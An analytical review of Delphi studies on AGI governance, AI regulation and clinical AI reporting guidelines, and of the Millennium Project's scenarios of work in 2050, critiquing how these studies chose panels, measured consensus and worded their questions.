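Four of the six lists cover what a UN agency should require or how it should work. A participant who opposed such an agency could only score the details low, skip them or write a comment. The other two cover rules in "a nonmilitary AGI governance system", although one participant expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research, and another asked how a civilian agency could stop armies from spreading it.

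The wording had moved in this direction during the study. The original interview question was about the powers needed to make "an international AGI treaty" effective. The body of the Phase 1 report refers instead to a UN convention, and the November slides refer to "the UN Agency". As a result, no Phase 2 question dealt specifically with Goertzel's doubt that treaties would work at all, although the decentralised model is close to what he favours.

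The summary of the Phase 2 report states that most of the panel agreed that AGI governance must be both global and national, but no question covered this. The closest item was a requirement to comply with a possible UN convention, which 57 per cent of respondents scored 9 or 10. The two governance models built around a UN agency came second and last, and fewer than half of each model's raters expected it to be highly effective.

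### Recommendations and objections

The summary also turns most of the requirements into recommendations to developers, governments, the UN and users, largely regardless of their ratings. It includes all four of the lowest-rated requirements, and the log of AGI use appears twice. The off switch that topped the first list has no recommendation of its own. The closest recommendations are that an AGI should pause itself after unexpected behaviour and should not control its own power switch.

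The full report prints pages of comments, which the Millennium Project edited down, and many object to what the summary recommends:

| Recommendation | Scored 9 or 10 | An objection from the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Respect Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% | The laws are a plot device whose failings Asimov himself parodied |
| Developers prove that an AGI is safe before they get a licence | 57% | "Safety" is too vague; start with red lines, such as a ban on self-replication |
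| Auditors check training material for bias | 49% | Nobody could check trillions of words, or agree on whose values to apply |
| Authorities can intercept chips bound for serious repeat offenders | 38% | The UN has no such powers, and the rule would feed a black market |
| Users keep a log of AGI use | 33% | The log would invite violations of privacy |
| Software in the AGI allows continuous auditing | 29% | It does little about people who ignore laws and treaties |

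The off switch was popular but had critics. One warned that shutting down an AGI could do damage, and that someone might trigger the switch by mistake or use it to attack the system. They suggested turning off parts of the AGI at a time instead. Another participant thought an AGI should be free to turn itself off unless it was running critical infrastructure.

These objections may be the most useful result of the exercise, because a legislator could act on them without knowing how many people held each view. The summary mentions doubts about whether the UN could enforce rules, given its record on land mines and nuclear weapons. It responds that most participants saw unregulated AGI as a threat to human existence, but this was another question they had not been asked.

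### The case for an open panel

The project recruited through its Nodes and contacts, and anyone who read the public invitation could use the access code. The published list of participants includes Stuart Russell, two science fiction authors, a former Chilean energy minister and five people from one Basque business group. It also includes Glenn, Gordon and two other members of the team running the study, who could therefore rate their own proposals. The overview describes the 229 participants as "artificial general intelligence experts", which doesn't fit this list, and the report doesn't break down the scores by expertise.

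The organisers deliberately sought a wide range of participants. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* argues that rules for AGI will not work if only a few specialists and powerful countries draw them up. The Phase 2 report adds that trusted rules will need politicians, lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AI experts. It also sees a benefit in people signing in without answering, since they could read the proposals and learn from them. Glenn has since chaired a UN expert panel on AGI, so the project has also worked with a small group.

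Much of the argument is sound, because how far to restrict a technology that could do great good and great harm depends partly on values. Participants who compared AGI with medicines and aircraft also brought up experience that a panel of computer scientists might have missed.

But the open invitation did not produce a representative sample of the people who would live under the rules. About 39 per cent of the participants were from Europe and 3 per cent from Africa, and three-quarters of those who gave their gender were men. The published list has twelve people in Sofia and four in all of Africa, probably because of where the project's contacts are. If the aim is to keep a few powerful groups from deciding for everyone, it would be better to recruit equal numbers from each region or a random sample of the public.

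## Academic Delphi studies on AI ethics and governance

Anyone who read the Millennium Project's invitation could rate its proposals, whereas university and think-tank researchers who run Delphi studies on AI usually pick a few dozen specialists. Their panels have worked on ethical principles, regulation and research priorities. Some organisers want the panel to agree on a list, while others want to learn where it disagrees, and the two aims require different questions.

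### A list or a map

Hendricks-Sturrup, Simmons and colleagues used a modified Delphi to draw up principles in *Developing Ethics and Equity Principles, Terms, and Engagement Tools*. The first round of such a study typically collects candidate principles. In later rounds, panellists rate each one, usually for importance, and the organisers drop those with low scores. The study can end when enough principles have passed the consensus threshold, or when the ratings no longer change.

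Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 to draw out opposing positions on a policy question and the arguments for them. The organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree and give them statements that some will reject. Panellists rate how desirable and how probable or feasible each proposal is, and give their reasons. The organisers can stop once another round would bring out no new position or argument, even if the panel still disagrees strongly.

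If asked to rate the importance of transparency from 1 to 5, most panellists will probably answer 4 or 5, but the same people may split evenly on whether developers should have to publish their training data even if competitors benefit. The first question suits a study that aims to list agreed principles, and the second suits one that aims to map disagreements.

*The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than a hundred policy Delphis, identifies fourteen crucial decisions in designing, running and analysing such a study.

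### Ranking research questions

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi study to set priorities for research on AI forecasting. The organisers invited 32 experts, mostly with experience in economics or in forecasting technology or AI, and 15 took part. The first questionnaire asked which questions and methods deserved priority and what the field was neglecting. The organisers merged the replies into lists and sent them back for comment, and then 12 of the 15 rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

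The panel rated how best to check forecasts of AI progress against past data or near-term developments as the most important question, with an average of 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers, with 4.54. Separate scores for importance and feasibility showed that the panel considered it important to find out how well long-term forecasting of AI can work (4.1), but rated this the least feasible of all the questions (2.13).

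Combining statistics with human judgment scored highest of the methods for importance, at 4.52. The Delphi method scored 3.69 and forecasting tournaments 2.99, although people who agree to join a Delphi may well think highly of the method. Only seven people rated the Delphi method and eight rated tournaments, and their ratings varied widely, so the gap between the two could easily be due to chance.

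Panellists could discuss each other's ideas before rating them, but they rated them only once, so nobody could revise a score after seeing the group's. The organisers then combined the results with their own expertise and filled gaps, so the published agenda is partly theirs. They warned readers not to dismiss questions with low scores, because at least one expert had named each one as a priority.

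### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

*Governing rapid technological change*, published online in December 2025, reports a policy Delphi that researchers at the think tank Demos Helsinki ran in spring 2024. They tested their questions at a meeting of experts in Brussels, then invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 answered the second, including 12 who answered both. Three of the 29 participants came from industry.

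In the first round, which had 18 items, panellists rated statements about the future for probability and desirability, ranked lists of issues, and explained their answers. The second round had 12 items and concentrated on policy options. The organisers gave the panel only general findings from the first round and did not ask anyone to reconsider an answer, partly because panellists who joined in the second round had no earlier answers to revise. In effect, they ran two linked surveys, which suits a search for opposing views but can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind after reading the other side's reasons.

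The clearest result is a gap between what panellists wanted and what they expected:

| Statement | Desirability (average, 1–5) | Probability (average, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance exists by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
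| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The panel also rated what would keep the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, useful as the technology changes. Two-thirds called sufficient money and staff for enforcement "very important". That item averaged 4.44 out of 5, well above a technology-neutral definition of AI (3.61) and regulatory sandboxes (3.39), where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The organisers conclude that lasting regulation depends more on enforcement than on how the law is drafted. But panellists could give every item a 5, so they did not have to choose between better-resourced enforcement and a better definition.

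### Where the European panel split

Almost half the panel thought severe restrictions on large AI models were desirable, about a quarter thought them undesirable and the rest were neutral. The panel also disagreed about whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, and about a new scientific body for AI. The middle half of the answers about that body covered three points of a five-point scale. In their comments, some panellists worried about near-term harm to society and others about threats to human survival, although their numerical ratings of the risks were similar.

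The study's consensus rule makes some of these splits hard to see. The organisers added the shares of answers for each pair of neighbouring scores, took the largest total, and called it high consensus above 80 per cent, medium above 70 and low above 60. The thresholds came from an earlier study, but which scores counted as agreement depended on the answers, and a neutral 3 could be paired with the score above or below it.

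When panellists rated how far the EU's Data Act would help with enforcing the AI Act, 26 per cent chose 2, 37 per cent chose 3, 26 per cent chose 4 and 11 per cent chose 5. The study measures consensus by adding the shares for adjacent ratings. Ratings 2 and 3 together reach 63 per cent, as do 3 and 4, so it reports low consensus both that the Data Act is neutral to somewhat unimportant and that it is neutral to somewhat important. On restricting large models, 41 per cent said it was unlikely and 41 per cent were neutral, which counts as high consensus under the same rule. The organisers were surprised by how much consensus or neutrality they found, some of which results from this rule.

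The ranking of priorities is weaker still. The 21 panellists ranked five aspects of AI governance from 1 to 5, and the study reports that transparency, fairness and trustworthiness came first and citizen participation last. Random ranking would have given each item a total of about 63, and the actual totals ran from 59 to 66, well within the range expected by chance. The organisers suggest that experts prefer technical measures to citizen participation when forced to choose, but these totals can't support that.

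### The claim to be first

The organisers write that very few Delphis, if any, had dealt with AI governance and mechanisms such as transparency rules, citing Alon, Haidar and colleagues' 2025 *Futures* review of recent Delphi studies on AI. They add that most Delphis on AI concern its use in fields such as health care, education and manufacturing, and that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first policy Delphi on governing AI itself.

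In 2020, a European panel rated 52 ways of dealing with AI's ethical problems, including laws and regulators. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The Demos Helsinki researchers discuss that study but object that it deals with measures in general terms and doesn't connect them to the laws of any particular place. In 2023, the Millennium Project's panel rated five models of global AI governance.

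An American Delphi study published a few months later does connect them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online RAND study in which 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure in early 2025.

### Four panels side by side

| Study | Panel | Rounds | Dropout | Consensus threshold | Result |
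|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, research agenda | 15 | 2 | 3 of 15 | None; ranked by average | Checking forecasts and making them useful come first |
| Stahl and colleagues, mostly Europe | 41, 26 and 43 usable replies | 3 | Unknown, because replies were untraceable | No figure set | No consensus; testing methods chosen most often |
| *Governing rapid technological change*, EU | 22, then 19 | 2 | 10 of 22, with 7 newcomers | Over 60, 70 or 80% on two neighbouring scores | Enforcement matters most; desirable measures seem unlikely |
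| Romanosky and colleagues, US | 24 | 3 | Not in RAND's summary | Not in RAND's summary | Little optimism; voluntary measures most promising |

One person can change a result when a panel is small. In the European policy Delphi, 58 per cent of 19 people rated international treaties important, just short of the threshold for low consensus. One more such rating would have raised the share to 63 per cent and met the threshold.

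Stahl and colleagues couldn't track participants from round to round because their ethics committee allowed them to collect only anonymous data. Twenty-six people gave usable replies in the second round and 43 in the third, so at least 17 of those who made the final choice had not contributed to the ratings that produced the shortlist.

### Why regulation did badly

The European panel in Stahl and colleagues' study and the American panel in RAND's both seem to have been unenthusiastic about binding rules. None of the 15 measures that reached the final round of the European study was legislative. RAND's panel placed mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising measures, and considered voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. By contrast, 80 per cent of the answers in the policy Delphi were against continued reliance on industry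 self-regulation.

The scoring method explains much of the European result. Stahl and colleagues averaged each measure's scores for desirability, feasibility and probability, and the 15 measures with the highest averages went through to the last round. For example, a new law that scored 4.8 for desirability, 3.2 for feasibility and 2.8 for probability would average 3.6 and lose its place to an education campaign that scored 4 on all three, even though panellists found the law more desirable. Legislation was not among the 15 measures on the final ballot, so panellists could not choose it. Stahl and colleagues had noted that many differences between measures were too small to justify an exact ranking, but the cut-off at 15 relied on such a ranking.

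The American result probably has more to do with politics. RAND's participants thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years, and by the end of the study they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of the 11 categories. An expert who wants mandatory audits can still call them unpromising because they doubt Congress will pass them. The policy Delphi's panel, which included hardly anyone from industry, instead considered what the EU should do.

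### Agreement on vague items

Most of the measures that scored best in Stahl and colleagues' study were broad, such as education campaigns, investigative journalism and exchanging good practice, and few applied only to AI. The researchers had expected specialists to favour more specific remedies. A panellist can support an education campaign without deciding who pays for it, what it teaches or what else the money could have bought.

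Such support may settle little. In the final round, panellists could choose up to three measures, and methods for testing AI systems thoroughly came top, with 16 choices from 43 people. Supporters gave different answers on who should put these methods into practice, including "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". They also disagreed on what success would look like.

The organisers explain the lack of consensus differently. They argue that "AI" covers too many technologies for one discussion, and that its ethical problems are too entangled for each to have its own remedy. They suggest studying how companies, regulators and users affect each other as a system. This may be right, but a panel would still have to decide what each group should do.

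Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in which almost everyone agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. That complaint is vague enough that people who want strict new laws and people who think governments don't understand the technology well enough to regulate it can both agree with it.

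### Designs that would do better

Organisers can make vague agreement less likely by describing each proposal as a legislator would, with a named authority, a duty and a penalty. They can also tie each measure to the harm it is meant to reduce. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is a single-round survey of 76 specialists on the effectiveness of 27 measures against four types of risk. A Delphi could use the same grid of measures and risks and add a second round in which participants respond to each other's reasons.

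To show how panellists weigh trade-offs, a Delphi study needs questions that make them give something up. The 272-expert risk study had panellists divide 100 points between levels of severity. An organiser could similarly have them divide 100 inspectors between auditing large models, handling complaints and checking high-risk products, or choose between a broad law with 50 inspectors and a narrow one with 200. Choosing between the two laws would test the policy Delphi's finding about enforcement much better than separate ratings do.

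Before sending the first questionnaire, researchers should specify which scores count as agreement, and they should not count neutral answers for either side. A policy Delphi should include the items that most divide the panel in later rounds, since a shortlist of the highest averages removes them. Rating desirability and feasibility separately would let a popular but unlikely law stay under consideration.

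Organisers could track changes of mind while keeping panellists anonymous. Each panellist could invent a code word and enter it in every round, which would link their answers without revealing their name. Organisers could then compare rounds using only the people who answered in both, and check whether those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

The small size of panels, often a few dozen people, is harder to fix because specialists are busy. Stahl and colleagues approached 231 people and received 41 usable replies in the first round, while the policy Delphi invited 203 and received 22. Small panels are less of a problem for a study that maps the range of views than for one that produces a list. Three people from industry can raise an objection that nobody else has thought of, but they can't show how common it is among companies.

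## Delphi consensus behind reporting guidelines for clinical AI

Panels on AI governance have often failed to agree, or have agreed only on items too vague to act on. Medical researchers have used the Delphi method for a narrower question, what information a published study of medical AI must include, and their panels usually agree. The resulting reporting guidelines are checklists on which authors note the page where each item appears.

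### What the studies left out

Doctors at a hospital considering software that looks for cancer in scans need to know which version the trial tested, what happened to blurred scans, who acted on the software's findings and what mistakes it made. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, searched the US register of clinical trials in May 2019 and found 316 trials of AI, of which only 62 were complete and seven had published results. Journal editors told the guidelines' organisers that authors often left out details such as the software version and how inputs were handled.

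A missing detail can change what a result means. Suppose the software receives scans from 1,000 patients, rejects 100 as too blurred, and reads 855 of the other 900 correctly. If the researchers leave out the rejected scans, they can report 95 per cent accuracy, although only 85.5 per cent of patients got a correct reading.

Randomised trials already had a checklist, CONSORT, which dates from 1996. One of its 25 items requires authors to describe the treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it. For a drug, that means the dose and schedule, but it is less clear how much detail is enough for software, because the developer may update it between the earlier tests and the trial, or during the trial.

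Studies of prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease, had similar gaps. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) cites at least 731 such studies on Covid-19 from the first year of the pandemic alone, and many reviews that found key details missing from prediction model studies. With some machine-learning models, readers could not tell which facts about a patient the model used.

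### From candidate items to a checklist

Most developers of these guidelines follow a procedure that the EQUATOR Network, an international initiative to improve reports of health research, recommends:

1. A small steering group searches published studies and older checklists for facts that authors should have reported, and turns them into candidate items.
2. A larger panel rates the items online, often from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical), and can comment or propose new ones. In a second round the panel rates the revised list, usually after seeing the first round's results.
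3. A smaller group meets to discuss the items and votes each one in or out. The organisers set the consensus threshold beforehand.
4. Other experts try out the draft, and the organisers fix unclear wording.
5. The organisers publish the checklist with an explanation of each item.

Organisers call this a "modified" Delphi because it includes a meeting. Discussion in person or by video brings back the social pressure that RAND's researchers wanted to avoid, though members usually vote anonymously.

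### SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, 2020

One team developed two guidelines side by side. CONSORT-AI covers the report of a finished trial. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial starts, and Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, describe it. Both add AI items to a general checklist. The table follows the items for CONSORT-AI:

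| Stage | People | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search and consultation, 2019 | 4 organisers, a steering group of 15 and 19 other experts | 29 candidates |
| First Delphi round, from September 2019 | 103 of 169 invited | 29 rated |
| Second Delphi round | 91 | 29 rated; 12 more proposed during the survey |
| Two-day meeting in Birmingham, January 2020 | 31 | 41 discussed, 14 accepted |
| Pilot | 34 | 14, with changes of wording only |

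The Delphi rounds added items and removed none. All the cuts were made at the meeting, where an item needed 80 per cent of the votes to stay. Only about 16 of the 41 candidates survived, allowing for a few that the group merged or split. The Delphi therefore served mainly to advise the 31 people at the meeting, who had the panel's scores and comments in front of them. The organisers had picked these people from the panel to represent the different professions.

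Six of the 14 items cover the software and its use: which version the researchers tested, how they obtained the input data, what they did about poor or missing data, what skills users needed, what the software produced, and how its output affected decisions about patients. Another covers the analysis of errors. Liu and colleagues explain that an AI can make mistakes that people neither foresee nor notice, and that many hospitals could be using it when it does.

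The CONSORT-AI item on poor or missing data got 77 per cent in the first vote, which means 24 of the 31 if everyone voted, one short of the threshold. After a long discussion the group reworded it, agreed unanimously to vote again, and accepted it with 97 per cent. Support for the matching item in SPIRIT-AI rose from 73 to 97 per cent.

Rewording an item and voting again after it narrowly missed agreement is much less of a concern here than in a forecasting study, because the purpose of the meeting was to find wording that people would accept. In a forecasting study, a second vote would look suspicious because the new wording might account for the agreement, as it probably did with RAND's IQ machine.

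Some AI systems keep learning from new data while in use, so their performance can change after the trial. The group discussed these systems at length but decided against an item on them because members knew of no real example in health care. The organisers promised to return to the subject in a later version.

### The guidelines that followed

Other groups have since written guidelines for other kinds of study. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the stage at which a few clinicians first use an AI with real patients. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests, and *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues,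 2025) covers language models.

| Guideline | What it covers | How experts took part | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, 2020 | Plans and reports of clinical trials | Two rounds (103 and 91 people), then a meeting of 31 | 15 and 14 new items |
| DECIDE-AI, 2022 | First small-scale use with patients | Two rounds (123 and 138), then a meeting of 16 | 17 AI items and 10 general ones |
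| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | Two rounds (170 and 200), then a meeting of 28 | 27 items |
| TRIPOD-LLM, 2025 | Language models in health care | A shortened Delphi | 19 items, 14 of them for every study |
| FUTURE-AI, 2025 | Designing, testing and running medical AI | Delphi among 117 experts from 50 countries | 30 practices under six principles |
| STARD-AI, 2025 | Accuracy of diagnostic tests | A survey of experts, then a modified Delphi and a pilot | A minimum list based on the general STARD checklist |
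| CHART, 2025 | Chatbots that give health advice | A Delphi | Items on the model, prompts, testing, human oversight and limitations |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, lists FUTURE-AI's principles as fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. These principles concern how to build and run an AI, so *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* distinguishes FUTURE-AI from guidelines about reporting.

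According to *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, researchers set up a group in 2025 to write another reporting guideline, for studies that use language models to analyse material such as interviews, again using a Delphi process.

### Why agreement is a sensible aim here

A reporting guideline is partly a convention, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on, where agreement makes the choice correct. If authors, editors and readers all expect a trial report to give the software version, readers know to look for it and can compare one trial with another. A panel can help to create that expectation. Agreement does not make a forecast correct in the same way. If all 272 experts in the AI risk study had put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent, that figure could still have been wrong.

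Several things that weaken a forecast do less harm to a reporting guideline, which is a convention. A researcher who gives way to the majority over a checklist item can still use the checklist. Shared members are a reason to doubt that two forecasting teams are independent, but they may help groups that write guidelines. Gary Collins, an Oxford medical statistician, helped to write SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, which probably makes the checklists easier to use together.

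The voters can also help put the convention into practice. CONSORT-AI's contributors included staff of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* group and the American and British medicines regulators. A journal editor who votes for an item can then ask authors to report it, though they may not comply. Forecasters have no similar way to help make a predicted date come true.

The items are also much more specific than those that did best in Stahl and colleagues' study of AI ethics. For example, a reader can check whether a report gives the software version.

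A panel can choose useless items, whereas a country can choose either side of the road to drive on without being wrong. Reporting guidelines exist to help readers judge studies, and whether a particular item does so is a question of fact. FUTURE-AI depends even more on facts, since its principles are supposed to make AI safer and more trustworthy in use. A panel can agree that developers should explain a model's output, but only a study of doctors using the explanations can show whether the explanations improve their decisions.

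### Who was on the panels

Collins and colleagues give the most detailed account of a panel. Of the 200 people in TRIPOD+AI's second round, 145 came from the UK, the United States, the Netherlands or Canada. Ten came from Asia, three from South America and one from Africa. Participants could choose more than one field, and 78 chose statistics and data science while 72 chose AI. Three represented patients and one worked in ethics.

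DECIDE-AI's organisers set out to recruit from 20 groups, including psychologists, hospital managers and insurers, and recruited people from all of them, across 18 countries in total. They also calculated scores for each group separately, so that a small group's objections would not be hidden by a large group's scores. Even so, the steering group had recommended 83 of the 123 people in the first round.

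The panel's make-up hardly matters for an item such as the software version, but it matters more for items about the setting where the AI is used. CONSORT-AI requires authors to describe what a hospital needs to run the AI, such as special hardware or a connection to a cloud service. Panellists from hospitals with unreliable power or internet might also have wanted to know what staff did when the AI was unavailable, which the checklist doesn't cover.

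The result of a Delphi vote can depend on who is invited to the panel, as TRIPOD+AI's item on patient and public involvement shows. The item requires authors to describe any patient or public involvement in the study, or to state that there was none. In the second round, 69 per cent of the panel supported it, just under the 70 per cent threshold. It would probably have passed if the panel of 200 had included more than three patient representatives.

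The steering group kept the item for discussion anyway. It also held an unplanned meeting with nine members of a patient and public group, two of whom later joined the consensus meeting. The item is in the final checklist. That seems a good outcome, but it means the organisers could overrule the vote. All steering group members had also been free to take part in the Delphi.

### Votes without tests

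The 2020 panel had little evidence to work with. The register contained seven published trials, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that completed trials could not always support the panel's decisions, so experts had to guess which reporting omissions would matter.

Panellists' importance ratings may not distinguish much between items. In DECIDE-AI's first round, 52 of the 54 candidate items had a median of 7 or more out of 9, the range labelled "important and critical". A panellist loses nothing by calling another item critical, but study authors have to complete the resulting checklist, and TRIPOD+AI's has 27 items divided into 52 subitems. Organisers could make panellists choose by letting each keep only a fixed number of items.

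The two items with a median below 7 were about health economics, such as whether the AI was worth its cost. Both had a median of 6 and an interquartile range of 2 to 9, so at least a quarter of the panel scored them 2 or lower and at least a quarter gave them the top score. Vasey and colleagues dropped the items, citing many comments that economics was a separate part of evaluating an AI. A separate checklist, CHEERS-AI, now covers it.

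There is some evidence that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022, *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*). But a complete report can describe a poor study. Researchers can satisfy CONSORT-AI's item on errors by explaining why they did not analyse any, and Collins and colleagues warn against using TRIPOD+AI to judge a study's quality.

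A guideline's organisers could test whether an item helps without holding a vote. SaferAI tested its reviewer by planting a flaw, and the organisers could do the same with a trial report, for example by adding a change of software halfway through. They would give half the reviewers a version with the relevant item filled in. If both halves spot the flaw equally often, the item may not be worth the time authors spend on it.

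### Overlapping checklists

A study that tests how well a chatbot diagnoses illness from patients' messages falls under several reporting guidelines. CHART applies because the chatbot gives health advice, TRIPOD-LLM because it runs on a language model, and STARD-AI because the study measures diagnostic accuracy. DECIDE-AI also applies if clinicians are trying the chatbot with real patients for the first time. *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression* provides another list for chatbots that treat depression, which its research team agreed on internally, without a Delphi.

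Researchers sometimes use a reporting checklist that doesn't fully fit their study. In *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, researchers used language models to compare medical guidelines on penile cancer and reported that part of the work using the CHART checklist. Their chatbot did not give health advice, so they marked some items as partly met or not applicable.

Having several checklists mostly adds paperwork, because they seldom seem to conflict. CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM all have an item on poor or missing input data and another on the expertise that users need. TRIPOD+AI's organisers took candidate items from at least eight earlier checklists, including SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. They also replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist with a single list that covers both traditional statistical models and machine learning. Replacing old checklists is probably the best way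 to limit their number, but it takes time, which is a harder problem than the number of checklists.

### Keeping up with language models

CONSORT-AI took 16 months from registration in May 2019 to publication in September 2020. TRIPOD+AI took five years from its announcement in April 2019. Its second Delphi round closed in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, and the checklist came out in April 2024. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* set out the plans for STARD-AI in 2021, and the guideline was published in September 2025.

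Meanwhile, researchers were publishing studies of language models without a suitable reporting guideline to follow. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, on radiology, explains why the older checklists did not fit. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so readers need to know how many times the researchers asked it. It may also have seen the test questions during training, in which case a high score proves little. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* cites a review of health chatbot studies, which differed widely in how they reported the model's version, the prompts and the date the questions were asked.

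Gallifant and colleagues tried to develop TRIPOD-LLM faster. They registered it in May 2024, about two weeks after TRIPOD+AI appeared, released a first version that July and published it in a journal in January 2025. A steering group of five and a panel of 13 drew up 64 candidate items from the TRIPOD checklists, which were then assessed in a shortened Delphi process. The organisers accept that this speed may have reduced consensus and the breadth of opinion.

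The checklist is meant to be updated. The expert panel is to meet every three months to consider new research and public comments, and can recommend keeping, revising, merging, splitting or removing each item. The steering group then redrafts the list and the panel approves it. Panel members can also call an extra review if something unexpected happens. An accompanying website shows researchers only the questions that apply to their kind of study. Researchers reporting on a model that sorts medical notes, for instance, don't have to answer questions about summaries.

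Regular revisions address the delay, but they make the guideline less useful as a convention. Two studies a year apart may follow different versions, so the organisers ask authors to cite the one they used. A reviewer may know only an older list. The plan does not include a new Delphi for each revision, so a small panel is responsible for the changes, and the wider group of editors, regulators and patients can only send in comments.

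How much speed matters in developing guidelines depends on the kind of study. A clinical trial may take years, and its investigators need to know at the start what they will have to report at the end, so a checklist that changes every few months would be a nuisance. But researchers can test a chatbot on a set of questions in a few weeks, and the company may have withdrawn the model by the time a five-year Delphi process ends.

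## Turning expert judgments into scenarios of work and AGI

Futures researchers often turn an expert panel's answers into scenarios, which the Millennium Project describes as stories that connect a future world to the present by cause and effect. If a survey put unemployment at 24 per cent in 2050, for example, a scenario might add who lost their jobs, what governments did about it and how people live afterwards. The Millennium Project has written scenarios about AI for two studies, one on work and one on the governance of AGI.

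### How the study of work was organised

The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), a draft of the final report on work, describes a study that took three years and went through these steps:

| Step | What happened | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search of more than thirty studies of future work for questions they had missed or answered badly | The project's team |
| Survey | Real-Time Delphi, in which people could return and change their answers | 298 experts |
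| Drafting | Three scenarios of about ten pages each | The project's team |
| Comment and revision | Three more Real-Time Delphis on the drafts | More than 450 people |
| Workshops | National groups read the scenarios and proposed strategies | 30 workshops in 29 countries |
| Rating | Five expert panels rated 93 proposed actions for effectiveness and feasibility | Hundreds of people in over 50 countries |

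Elsewhere in the draft, 450 is the number of people in all nine Delphis, so it is unclear how many commented on the scenarios.

Before drafting starts, the organisers can combine experts' answers by a fixed rule, such as an average, but no such rule exists for comments on a scenario. If one reader finds it too gloomy and another finds it too cheerful, the writers have to choose between them or compromise.

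### The unemployment forecasts

The survey's best-known question was about unemployment. *Unemployment Rates to 2050*, an online summary, reproduces the wording. Panellists were to suppose that social, political and economic systems stayed the same while technology and globalisation kept advancing, and to estimate what percentage of the world "could be unemployed". The averages of 279 answers rose steadily from the 6 per cent or so of 2015:

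| Year | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 11% |
| 2030 | 16% |
| 2040 | 20% |
| 2050 | 24% |

In *2050*, Daheim and Wintermann's report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, European panellists expected unemployment of 21 per cent by 2050 and North Americans 26 per cent. A few people expected 50 per cent or almost total unemployment. On a scale from 0 to 10, the panel scored robotics (7.51) above AI (6.81) as a cause of technological unemployment. Sixty per cent favoured an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not.

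The forecast for 2020 was much too high. The UN's International Labour Organization puts world unemployment that year at only 6 to 7 per cent, even though the Covid-19 pandemic had closed businesses everywhere. The rate was 5 to 6 per cent in 2019 and had fallen to about 5 per cent by 2024, so it would have to triple in six years to reach the panel's figure for 2030.

The condition in the question doesn't explain the forecast's error, since economic systems changed little between 2015 and 2019. The wording may explain more of it. "Could be" invites people to name a level they consider possible, which is higher than the level they expect. The question also uses "percent of the world", whereas statisticians count only people who are looking for work, as a share of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. A panellist who thought of everybody without a job would have given a much larger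 number.

Panellists with more expertise in AI and technology were less accurate for 2020, with an average estimate of 14 per cent. Experienced forecasters also gave higher figures for 2050 than inexperienced ones, 27 per cent against 21. Daheim and Wintermann note that estimates rose with knowledge of forecasting and technology, which might make the high figures for 2050 look more credible. The technologists' larger error for 2020 weakens that case, though we can infer little about 2050 from an error over five years. The language models that now worry many workers did not exist when the panel answered.

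The numbers have also grown as they were repeated. According to the summary of the 2019 draft, "a growing body of artificial intelligence experts" believes that half the world could be unemployed by 2050 if systems stay the same, which is twice the survey panel's average under the same condition.

### Three stories about 2050

What governments do before AGI arrives is the main difference between the three scenarios:

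- ***It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag.*** Governments respond unevenly. Some introduce a basic income, many people become self-employed, and large companies often grow too powerful for governments to control.
- ***Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair.*** Governments fail to prepare for AGI. Unemployment soars in the 2030s and politics breaks down.
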